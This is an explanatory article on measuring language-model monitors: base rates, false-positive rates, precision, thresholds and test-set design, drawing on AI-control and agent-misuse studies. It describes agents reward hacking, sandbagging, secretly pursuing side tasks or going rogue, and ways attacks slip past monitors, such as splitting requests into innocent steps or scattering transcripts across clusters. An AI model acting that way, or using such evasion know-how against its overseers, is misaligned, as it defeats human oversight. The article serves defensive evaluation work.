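# Base rates and drift when language models monitor for malicious behaviour

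## What a language-model monitor is and how its errors are counted

Monitoring means using one AI system to read what another receives, writes or does, and to flag whatever looks malicious. The monitor is a language model or a small classifier built on one. The monitored model may be a chatbot that answers the public, or an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools such as a command line or an email account, reads the results and decides on its next step. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitors Google runs over Gemini to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic use monitors to review the records of agents that work inside the two companies, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*.

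Every monitor sometimes flags innocent work and sometimes misses malicious work. Both error rates are usually lower in tests than in use, and anyone building a monitor or deciding whether to rely on one needs to know by how much.

### From input to verdict

A monitor may receive a single prompt, a single action that an agent is about to take, or a whole transcript, which is the record of one session with its messages, tool calls, results and, where available, the model's reasoning. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines its monitor as a language model plus a prompt. The monitor reads a finished transcript, writes out some reasoning and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If the monitor refuses or returns no usable number, the score defaults to 5. Other monitors only answer yes or no. To turn scores into verdicts,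 the operator sets a threshold, and the system flags any case that scores above it.

The effect of a flag depends on when the monitor runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that reads the riskier actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, before they execute. If the monitor flags an action, it blocks the action and gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over. A false alarm usually makes the agent retry once.

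GovAI describes company monitors that read transcripts of actions that have already happened, flag the suspicious ones and pass those to human reviewers. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, and a correct flag may come after the damage is done. Most transcripts are not flagged, and no human reads them.

### What monitors look for

The oldest target is misuse by users who try to get harmful help from the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built Anthropic's defence against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how people disguise such requests. Some scatter the words of a forbidden question across the functions of a harmless-looking program and ask the model to put them together. Others split a harmful project into steps that each look innocent.

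In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants an instruction in a web page, email or file. The agent reads it during ordinary work and obeys it as if it came from the user. The programmer Simon Willison distinguishes this from agents doing damage by accident, and prompt injection worries him more.

An agent can also misbehave without an outside attacker. Much of this misconduct is mundane. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. The other extreme is scheming, which Storf and colleagues describe as a model covertly pursuing misaligned goals while behaving cooperatively to avoid detection.

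A monitor built for one of these targets can be nearly useless against another. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors that judge the content of a conversation with monitors that judge what the agent does. It scored both by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random malicious case a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. On prompt injections, the action-based monitors reached 0.99 and the content-based ones 0.52. The construction of the data largely explains the low content-based score. Malicious and benign transcripts both contain the planted instruction and differ in whether the agent followed it, so a monitor that judges the incoming text has very little information to tell them apart.

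### Prompted models, fine-tuned classifiers and probes

The simplest monitor is a prompted language model, which is an existing model given written instructions on what to look for. An operator can change the instructions in an afternoon. But Kramár and colleagues point out that reading all traffic with a model about as capable as the monitored one could double the cost of the service.

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that developers have trained further on labelled examples to do this one job. Cunningham and colleagues made theirs from Claude Haiku, using synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard are also fine-tuned classifiers. They take a policy as input and output "safe" or "unsafe", and they tend to be limited to the categories of harm they learned in training. The guard models that Pramod and colleagues tested had no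 category for prompt injection.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the monitored model's activations rather than on text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every word or word fragment it processes. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes the score w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights and b a constant, and averages it over the whole input. The model produces the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues got accuracy comparable to that of prompted Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) likewise reports that probes perform comparably to medium-sized prompted and fine-tuned monitors.

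Probes need access to the model's internals, so an outside firm that sees only text cannot use them. They can also fail badly on inputs unlike their training data. A linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long ones, where harmless code outweighs a short harmful passage in a plain average.

These kinds overlap. For example, *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) studies probes combined with a prompt. The system appends a short instruction after the user's message, reads the activations once and then discards the instruction.

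A trusted monitor is a model, usually a weaker one, that its operators judge unlikely to work against them. "Trusted" refers to loyalty rather than skill, so choosing a trusted monitor over a stronger one can mean accepting more errors.

### The four outcomes

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 10 are malicious. It flags 8 of the malicious transcripts and 100 of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but monitors of roughly this quality exist.

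| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 108 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 9,890 (true negatives) | 9,892 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures come from dividing one cell of this table by another.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | malicious cases ÷ all cases | 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1% |
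| False-positive rate (FPR) | flagged benign cases ÷ all benign cases | 100 ÷ 9,990 = 1.0% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | unflagged malicious cases ÷ all malicious cases | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |
| Recall | flagged malicious cases ÷ all malicious cases, or 1 − FNR | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Precision | flagged malicious cases ÷ all flagged cases | 8 ÷ 108 = 7.4% |

Names vary. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, write "miss rate" for the FNR and "false alarm rate" for the FPR.

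More than nine in ten flags from a monitor with an FPR of 1% are wrong here. Benign transcripts outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so the monitor wrongly flags about ten times as many transcripts as there are malicious ones to find. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not reveal this problem. The monitor's accuracy is 99.0%, while a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

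Precision therefore depends on both the monitor and the base rate. Many test sets are half malicious, including the 7,500 transcripts on which Storf and colleagues tested their monitors. If the monitor from the table is run on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign transcripts, it flags about 4,000 of the malicious ones and 50 of the benign ones. Its precision is now 99%, although the monitor is unchanged. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed limit on the FPR instead of the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall.

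Companies often publish a different number, the flag rate, which is the share of all cases that the monitor flags (1.08% in the example). Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% on Anthropic's production traffic. When nearly all traffic is benign, the FPR cannot be much above the flag rate, so a low flag rate is good evidence of few false alarms. It is no evidence about the FNR, because a broken monitor that flags almost nothing also has a very low flag rate.

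### Moving the threshold

The operator of a scoring monitor chooses where on its range of error rates to sit. Let the example above use a threshold of 6 on a ten-point scale. The same monitor on the same transcripts might then behave like this:

| Threshold | Malicious flagged (of 10) | Benign flagged (of 9,990) | FNR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 500 | 10% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
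| 6 | 8 | 100 | 20% | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 33% |

Raising the threshold can only remove flags, both false and true, so the FPR falls or stays the same, while the FNR rises or stays the same. A better monitor makes lower error rates possible, but the operator still has to trade one rate against the other.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor that combines activations with visible text to spot high-stakes conversations. The monitor caught 64.2% of them with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, and 74.2% at 10%. It missed about a third of cases at the 5% setting despite an AUROC of 0.957, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and most thresholds would produce more false alarms than any operator could handle. In the same paper, a probe for prompt injections had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 positive cases at the 5%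 setting.

Adding a stage of checking can lower one error rate while raising the other, just as moving a threshold does. In Anthropic's auto mode, a quick first pass blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the dangerous actions taken by overeager agents. When a slower second pass re-examines whatever the first one blocked, the FPR drops to 0.4% and the FNR rises to 17%. Both miss rates are based on only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true FNR after the second pass could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

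### What counts as one case

Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per action, while the tables above count transcripts. If each of n harmless actions has the same chance p of setting off an alarm, and the alarms are independent, a harmless session sets off at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao calculates 40% for p = 5% and ten actions. At 0.4% per action, a harmless session of a hundred actions would have a 33% chance. The true figure is lower if alarms cluster in the same sessions, and converting one rate into the other requires knowing how much they cluster. A published FPR therefore means little unless it states whether it is per action or per transcript.

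The FPR also depends on the choice of benign cases. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a monitor, and it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14% of harmless questions about security. The monitor therefore has no single FPR, and its rate in use depends on how many of the customers are security professionals.

For malicious transcripts, evaluators must decide whether a late flag counts as a catch. In one transcript from Pramod and colleagues, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the stolen passwords, and mails the data out at message 68. Under ordinary recall, a flag at message 71 counts as a success. Pramod and colleagues count a catch only if the monitor's first flag falls between the point where the agent first commits to harm and the point where the harm is complete. By that standard, every monitor they tested did poorly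 on attacks split into innocent-looking steps.

### Why security research got here first

Network intrusion detectors and malware classifiers had these problems long before language models were used for similar work. Attacks made up a tiny share of the data these programs read. Attackers could see which attempts failed, and they rewrote their tools. Datasets of examples also became outdated as new applications and attacks appeared each year.

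Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's 2010 paper "Outside the Closed World" was an early account of the resulting gap between laboratory and operational results in machine learning for intrusion detection. Researchers had published many systems that learned what normal traffic looks like and raised an alarm at anything else, but hardly any were in operational use. Sommer and Paxson attributed this more to the task than to the algorithms. A wrong product recommendation does a shop almost no harm, whereas each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and each miss may compromise the network. Normal traffic also varies far more than people expect, and there was very little good public data for training and testing. An alarm that means only "unusual" leaves the analyst to work out whether anything bad has happened. A language-model monitor can explain its alarms in words, but it still has to find rare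 attacks in very mixed traffic.

Drift is change over time in the traffic, the attacks, the monitored model or the definition of misconduct that alters a monitor's error rates. Temporal leakage occurs when a monitor is built or tuned using information that did not exist at the date the test simulates. An example is training a malware classifier on samples from March and then testing it on samples from January.

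## Work out the error rates the job requires

Before building or buying a monitor, an operator can calculate how low its error rates must be. The inputs are the number of cases the monitor will read, an estimate of the base rate, and the hours people can spend reviewing its flags. All of these depend on what counts as one case.

### Choose the unit

At auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% per action, a harmless session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

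In practice, false alarms cluster, because whatever triggers one usually persists through the session and triggers more. A security engineer testing a company's defences, for example, runs one alarming command after another. Suppose that all false alarms fall in a tenth of sessions, where the rate is 4% per action. The average across all sessions is still 0.4% per action, but only 10% of sessions contain a false alarm. To find the rate per session, an operator has to run the monitor on whole benign sessions and count those with a false alarm.

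Misses also cluster. If a monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, it will miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time. But a cover story that gets the first action past the monitor may well get the third past it too, and the chance of missing all three could then be anything up to 20%.

Counting by user changes the rates again. Suppose a monitor has an FPR of 0.1% per session and its errors are independent. If an operator suspends accounts after a single flag, a customer who runs 300 harmless sessions has a 26% chance of being suspended. Waiting for a second flag cuts that to about 4%, but attackers who are flagged only once then keep their accounts.

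Some attacks do not show up in any single transcript. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks in one conversation for a script that encrypts all files and saves the key, and in another for a web page that announces the files are encrypted and demands a bitcoin. Either request might pass as an exercise on its own, but the two outputs together make ransomware.

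To test monitors on such attacks, Stein and colleagues hid six attack transcripts among about 20 or 100 times as many benign ones. They scored each monitor by average precision, which is precision averaged across recall levels. At the higher ratio, random ranking would score about 0.01. On biological misuse at that ratio, a monitor that read one transcript at a time scored near zero. Their own system, Meerkat, clusters related transcripts and then has an agent look for groups that together form an attack. It scored 0.142, so most of its leads would still be false.

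The base rate is far lower when a system searches for groups of transcripts. If an attack is spread across six transcripts in a collection of 600, only one of about 63 trillion possible groups of six is the attack. No system can score them all, so it has to guess which transcripts belong together, and an attacker can interfere with that guess. When Stein and colleagues added text designed to scatter an attack's transcripts across clusters, Meerkat's average precision on a set of cyberattack cases fell from 0.10 to 0.01.

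The best unit for the calculation is usually the one somebody acts on. Operators may block actions, send transcripts for human review or suspend accounts. An operator who does all three needs a separate false positive rate for each.

### The precision formula

Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the FPR. Out of N cases, πN are malicious, and the monitor flags πRN of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and the monitor flags (1 − π)FN of those. Precision is the number of true flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

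precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Dividing true flags by false ones gives a version that is easier to use in one's head:

true flags / false flags = π/(1 − π) × R/F

The monitor affects the ratio of true to false flags only through its recall divided by its false positive rate (FPR). If one case in 10,000 is malicious, recall must be about 10,000 times the FPR for half the flags to be correct. Almost all the room for improvement is in the FPR. Raising recall from 50% to 100% doubles the ratio of true to false flags, whereas cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.01% multiplies it by a hundred.

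The formula lets anyone recompute a published precision for a different base rate, provided that R and F stay the same. This requires the malicious and benign cases in the test to resemble those in use. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained a simple classifier on agents' tool calls and calculated its precision for a 2% attack rate. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the benign sessions were difficult.

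### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its error rates while forgetting how rare the condition is. If a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to computer security.

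He imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records. If ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them malicious, and a base rate of 0.002%.

An FPR of 1 in 100,000 then gives one false alarm a day. Precision is 66% with perfect recall and 58% with 70% recall. Even an FPR as low as 1 in 1,000 gives 100 false alarms a day and a precision of about 2%. Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms at that point. He concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit a detector's usefulness.

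The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to the requirement, including the best detector in a large evaluation for the US military's research agency. However, that evaluation used simulated traffic, and Axelsson doubted that its false-alarm rates would hold on real traffic.

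He had to guess two of his inputs. He had no measurements of how often intrusions happen, and he assumed that a security officer would tolerate alarms that are false half the time. He considered that assumption generous, because studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would already have stopped trusting the device at that rate. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) still found no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. No single figure could define it, because what counts as low depends on the base rate.

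### A million sessions a day

Suppose an AI company's monitor reads a million sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious, and catches 90 of those 100. A person spends ten minutes reviewing each session the monitor flags. These figures are invented, and an operator can replace them with its own.

| FPR | False alarms per day | Precision | Review hours per day | Review time per attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
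| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,682 | 18.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% | 182 | 2 hours |
| 0.009% | 90 | 50% | 30 | 20 minutes |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 17 | 11 minutes |

At an FPR of 1%, the company needs about 210 people working eight-hour days to read the flags. At 0.1% it needs 23, and at 0.009% it needs four. The table assumes 90% recall throughout, which is optimistic for the lower rows because raising the threshold to reduce the FPR usually reduces recall too.

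To find the FPR that a job requires, choose the lowest acceptable precision P and solve the formula for F:

F = π/(1 − π) × R × (1 − P)/P

With a recall of 90%, the highest FPRs that still meet the target are these:

| Base rate | For 10% precision | For 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 70% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 8.2% | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 0.81% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 0.081% | 0.009% |

Once malicious cases are rare, each tenfold fall in the base rate requires an FPR about ten times lower. Few operators know their base rate in advance, so it makes sense to plan for several rows of this table and check which rows' requirements the monitor can meet.

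### What published error rates are worth when attacks are rare

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on programming agents that go rogue partway through a task, for example by stealing data or installing a backdoor. Their main language-model monitor, a prompted GPT-4.1-mini, had a recall of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6% on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean runs of the same tasks. Using the precision formula, they projected 60% precision at a base rate of 8.1%, which they call realistic.

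The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in a larger test set they built. They defend it as conservative compared with failure rates of 24% to 82% on other benchmarks. But researchers design those benchmarks to provoke failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents go rogue in ordinary work. If one run in a thousand is rogue, the same monitor's precision is 1.7%, meaning about 59 of every 60 flags are wrong.

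Even the 60% precision is uncertain, because the FPR is based on only six false alarms among 108 clean runs. The true FPR could plausibly be between about 3% and 12%, which alone puts precision at the 8.1% base rate between about 42% and 76%. The clean runs may also be harder to judge than ordinary traffic, since each one shares its task with a rogue run, and in that case the monitor would do better in use. But to reach 50% precision at a base rate of 0.1%, its FPR would have to fall by a factor of nearly 60.

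*PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a similar base rate, 8%. It tests whether a monitor can read the innocent-looking first steps of a run and predict that the run will end in misconduct. The 8% comes from studies of how often people send chatbots malicious requests, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. The paper calculates that, at this base rate, a monitor that correctly classifies 90% of malicious cases and 90% of benign ones has a precision of 44%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same monitor's precision is 0.9%.

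*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad runs and has a precision of at least 70% at the 8% base rate. None of the models it tested met both conditions, even though the standard is lenient. A monitor that only just passed could have a false positive rate of 2.8%. If one run in 10,000 were malicious, fewer than three in 1,000 of that monitor's flags would be correct.

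The research organisation METR published early tests in January 2026 in which an agent carried out an assigned task while secretly doing another. For each pairing of agent and monitor, METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs without a secret task. At that setting, monitors caught GPT-5 80% of the time on average when they could read its reasoning, according to figures that METR corrected in July. When they could not read its reasoning, they caught GPT-5 52% of the time.

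METR chose a 5% false positive rate because a lower one would have required many more innocent runs. With 120 innocent runs, only about six determine where the 5% threshold falls, and some of the resulting confidence intervals were about 50 percentage points wide. That rate is reasonable for an early comparison of monitors, but it is more than 500 times the 0.009% that the million-session example needs for 50% precision, and the monitor that performs best at 5% may not be the best at the lower rate.

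Demonstrating such a low rate takes a lot of benign data. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent benign runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true FPR is about 3/n, or 2.5% for 120 runs. To support a claim of 0.009%, an evaluator would need about 33,000 benign sessions with no false alarms.

The next table applies the formula to all these error rates. It adds two more monitors from Felicia and colleagues: OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a recall of 88% and an FPR of 0.9%, and a set of 847 pattern-matching rules.

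| Monitor | Recall | FPR | Precision at 50% malicious | At 8% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 94% | 60% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 99% | 89% | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| 847 rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 53% | 8.8% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| Invented 90%/90% monitor | 90% | 10% | 90% | 44% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Average monitor of GPT-5, reasoning visible | 80% | 5% | 94% | 58% | 1.6% | 0.16% |

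The 847 rules catch 86% of rogue runs, but they are almost useless because, at any base rate, a run they flag is hardly more likely to be rogue than one picked at random.

### Why accuracy, F1 and AUROC hide the problem

Two monitors can get nearly the same scores on the metrics that papers usually report, even if one has a hundred times the false positive rate (FPR) of the other. For example, if both have a recall of 90% but their FPRs are 1% and 0.01%, their accuracies on a test set that is half malicious are 94.5% and 95.0%, and their F1 scores are 0.942 and 0.947. But if one case in 10,000 is malicious, their precisions are 0.9% and 47%.

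Accuracy and F1 can even pick the wrong monitor. On a balanced test both scores favour GPT-4.1-mini over o4-mini in the table above, because GPT-4.1-mini catches more rogue runs. At a base rate of 0.1%, o4-mini's precision is five times as high. (Its FPR of 0.9% amounts to about one false alarm in 108 runs, so the true gap could be quite different.)

F1 can also leave out a lot of wasted work when evaluators calculate it only at a system's last stage. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulated 51 days of a company's emails, logins and chat messages, with a few employees acting against the company. A language model picked out suspicious employees, then read each one's full record and gave a verdict. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 of 0.80 on the verdicts. Each found the two insiders the test scored and accused the same innocent man, whose account one of the insiders had hijacked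 after a deceptive phone call.

Before any insiders began to misbehave, DeepSeek flagged one of 48 innocent employees (2.1%), and Llama flagged 39 (81.3%). Llama's final verdicts were as good as DeepSeek's only because the second stage investigated nearly everyone. Flynt therefore argues that evaluators should always report the false positive rate on innocent staff alongside F1.

AUROC also equals the area under a curve that plots recall against FPR. FPRs below 1% take up one hundredth of the horizontal axis, so performance in that range contributes at most 0.01 to the score. Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently there. Suppose one ranks 60% of attacks above every benign case and places the rest at random among the benign cases. The other ranks every attack above 80% of benign cases but below the remaining 20%. Both have an AUROC of 0.8, but the first catches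 60% of attacks with no false alarms, while the second catches nothing until its FPR reaches 20%.

Monitors with high AUROCs have had poor precision in practice. The classifier that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879. At a 2% attack rate, with the threshold fixed on training data, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, the formula gives a precision of 0.4%. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. With an open model, it had an AUROC of 0.930 and, at a 2% attack rate, a precision of 9.6%.

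Few published evaluations would reveal this. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models that judge whether another model's answers conceal an intention, such as political framing, and varied how common such answers were. GPT-4.1's precision looked high when they were common but fell sharply when they made up 5% of cases.

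The share of unflagged cases that are harmless is another reassuring figure that means very little. It is 99.999% in the million-session example, and it would still be 99.99% if the monitor caught no attacks.

Reporting recall at a fixed low FPR, chosen from the workload the operator can bear, is more useful. Pramod and colleagues fix the limit at 10%, which would allow about 100,000 false alarms a day in the million-session example. Limits of 1%, 0.1% and, where there are enough benign data, 0.01% would be more informative. Reports should also state the base rate used to calculate precision, and preferably give precision for several base rates. For example, a report on a hypothetical monitor might give a recall of 70% at an FPR of 0.1% per session, measured on 50,000 benign sessions, with a precision of 41% if one session in 1,000 is malicious and 6.5% if one in 10,000 is. Readers who know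 the recall, the FPR and the unit can calculate precision for any other base rate.

### When low precision is acceptable

Some people who know the base-rate problem well still prefer more alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse legitimate commands already present on a computer. The detector produced far more false positives than expected, which the paper attributes to the base rate. The paper still argues that having analysts sift through false alarms is better than risking a missed attack.

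Low precision is often acceptable. Reviewing flags is worthwhile if precision, the share of flags that are correct, exceeds the cost of one review divided by the loss that a correct flag prevents. If a ten-minute review costs $15 and can prevent $1 million of damage from an attack, precision only has to exceed 0.0015%. In the million-session example, an FPR of 1% means about 112 reviews for each attack found, at a cost of roughly $1,700. That is little to spend on detecting an attempt to get help with a biological weapon.

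But the argument assumes that somebody reads every flag. Suppose the company has 20 reviewers rather than 210. They can read 960 of the 10,089 flags a day, and if they pick at random they find about nine of the 100 attacks. If the company raises the threshold so that the FPR drops to 0.1% and recall to 70%, the monitor produces about 1,070 flags a day. The reviewers can read most of these, so they find about 63 attacks, even though the monitor flags fewer attacks than before. They could get much the same benefit by reading the highest-scoring flags first, provided that the monitor's scores rank cases well. Neither calculation allows for reviewers who stop paying attention after many false alarms in a row.

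The other defence of low precision is that false alarms can do little harm, but that depends on what a flag triggers. In auto mode, a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, so even an alarm in half of all long sessions may be tolerable. Suspending a customer's account or investigating an employee is much more serious, and wrongly suspecting 39 employees out of 48 would be unacceptable however little the monitor cost to run. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a middle course between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. Its "waiting-time policies" don't require the operator to act on each alarm at once. An operator with a noisy monitor can likewise let a single flag trigger closer logging or a second check, and reserve suspension for cases where the evidence has built up. Waiting is a poor choice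 when one successful action does all the damage. In that case, the operator has to block on the first flag and accept the interruptions, or find a monitor with a lower FPR.

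## Build test cases that resemble deployment

Every calculation in the previous section uses a recall and an FPR measured on test cases. Those rates hold in deployment only if the test cases resemble what the monitor will read there.

### Mistakes that security researchers made first

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers on subjects such as malware and network intrusion, drawn from the field's four leading conferences over the previous ten years. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for ten common mistakes, and a third helped to settle disputes.

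| Mistake | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the cases the system will meet |
| Label inaccuracy | Some cases carry the wrong label |
| Data snooping | Developers use information they would not have in practice, such as data from the future |
| Spurious correlations | The system learns accidental features of the data instead of the task |
| Biased parameter selection | Developers tune settings or thresholds on the test data |
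| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the system with simpler ones |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The reported figures ignore practical needs such as a low FPR |
| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers interpret error rates without considering how rare attacks are |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | Researchers test only in the laboratory and do not discuss the practical limits |
| Inappropriate threat model | The test ignores attackers who target the detector itself |

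Every paper had at least three of these problems. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping 73%. Some of these judgements are debatable. The papers' authors who replied to the reviewers' survey agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average.

Sampling bias often arises when researchers combine data from different places. Arp and colleagues showed this with two existing methods for detecting Android malware. They first trained and tested both on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets. When they repeated the experiment with malware that also came from Google Play, recall fell from 96% to 85% for one method and from 88% to 73% for the other. In the first experiment, the address play.google.com had been one of the strongest signs of a harmless app. Because of this spurious correlation, the classifier had partly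 learned to recognise the app store instead of the malware.

If a test set's malicious transcripts come from an artificial environment and its benign ones from customers, a monitor may be able to tell them apart by file names, lists of tools or length. This matters even for a prompted monitor that wasn't trained on the data, because a language model may find an artificial environment suspicious in itself.

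Wrong labels limit how low an FPR a test can measure. If 1% of the transcripts labelled benign are in fact malicious, a perfect monitor will appear to have an FPR of about 1%. Malware researchers often take labels from virus scanners, which give conflicting results. With agents, people may disagree about what counts as misconduct, for example when an agent loosens a file permission to get its work done. Such cases will also occur in deployment, and Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain ones from test data.

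A simple baseline can expose both a bad test set and a needlessly complicated system. In one dataset of vulnerable program code, Arp and colleagues found that certain memory buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one of the two classes. A simple linear classifier did better there than the neural network proposed for the task. The equivalent baseline for a language-model monitor is a keyword search or the shortest workable prompt. If a search for "hack" and "secretly" does nearly as well as the monitor, the attacks in the test set are probably too obvious.

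Before launch, it is hard to test a monitor anywhere but in the laboratory. A simulated company has a few dozen invented files and no impatient customers, and its agents rarely work for hours on a badly explained task. An operator can at least run the monitor silently on some real sessions, which will reveal many false alarms but few misses.

### Found, provoked and manufactured attacks

Because misconduct is rare, malicious transcripts are much harder to obtain than benign ones. Evaluators can search records of real use, provoke misconduct in an artificial setting, or manufacture the transcripts.

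In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguish between on-policy and off-policy transcripts. A transcript is on-policy if the monitored model produced it while running as it would in deployment, and off-policy if evaluators gave the model different instructions, retrained it or edited the transcript afterwards. In the usual off-policy method, evaluators tell the model to carry out a harmful side task, then replace that instruction with an innocent one before the monitor reads the transcript.

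Test cases taken from real use are the most realistic, but evaluators have only the misconduct that somebody noticed. AISI estimated the FNR of a monitor that detects cheating on evaluations by running it on examples that people had identified by hand. The monitor could still miss other cheating, so AISI treats its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds. Real cases also become outdated, because a transcript from last year's model is off-policy for this year's model.

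Provoked misconduct is on-policy as long as evaluators change only the model's surroundings. It shows the model's own behaviour, but in invented surroundings, and evaluators may need many runs to get a few cases. Off-policy methods let evaluators produce any attack in any quantity, including attacks that no model has yet tried, but the monitored model might never behave that way.

METR's MALT dataset contains both natural and manufactured cases. Its 10,919 transcripts record 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR was mainly looking for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by breaking the rules of the task, and sandbagging, in which it underperforms on purpose. About 170 transcripts show concerning behaviour that arose naturally, including 103 with reward hacking. None of these shows severe sandbagging, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to behave in ways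 that resemble it. Those runs produced most of the other 1,505 positive transcripts.

The instructed model often wrote that the user had told it to sabotage the work. METR had a second model rewrite these remarks, for example changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". The second model edited every reasoning trace, including those from uninstructed runs, so that signs of editing would not reveal which runs contained sabotage. This is a good precaution, but an agent that says it wants to sabotage the task is still easy to catch. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misconduct in MALT at an FPR of 5%, which probably overstates how well they would do in deployment.

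The natural cases are also biased, because METR found them through unusual scores, automated classification and searches for words such as "cheating" and "hack". Misconduct that left no such clues is missing. METR warns that the number of positive cases does not indicate how common the behaviour is.

People checked 1,014 of the benign transcripts. METR presumes another 8,229 are benign but estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong, so it reports monitor results only for the checked transcripts. Those are too few to demonstrate a false positive rate below about 0.3%.

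### One monitor, miss rates from 0.2% to 23%

Griffin and colleagues measured how much the choice of off-policy attacks matters. They used a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production, with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model. It read complete transcripts, including the reasoning. The monitored model, Qwen 3.8 27B, had an ordinary job configuring cloud computers and a harmful side task, such as weakening a security control.

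The researchers kept the monitor and the 30 tasks fixed and changed only how they produced the attacks. They then counted how often the monitor failed to flag attacks that achieved the harmful goal.

| Method of producing attacks | FNR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.2% | 0–1.2% |
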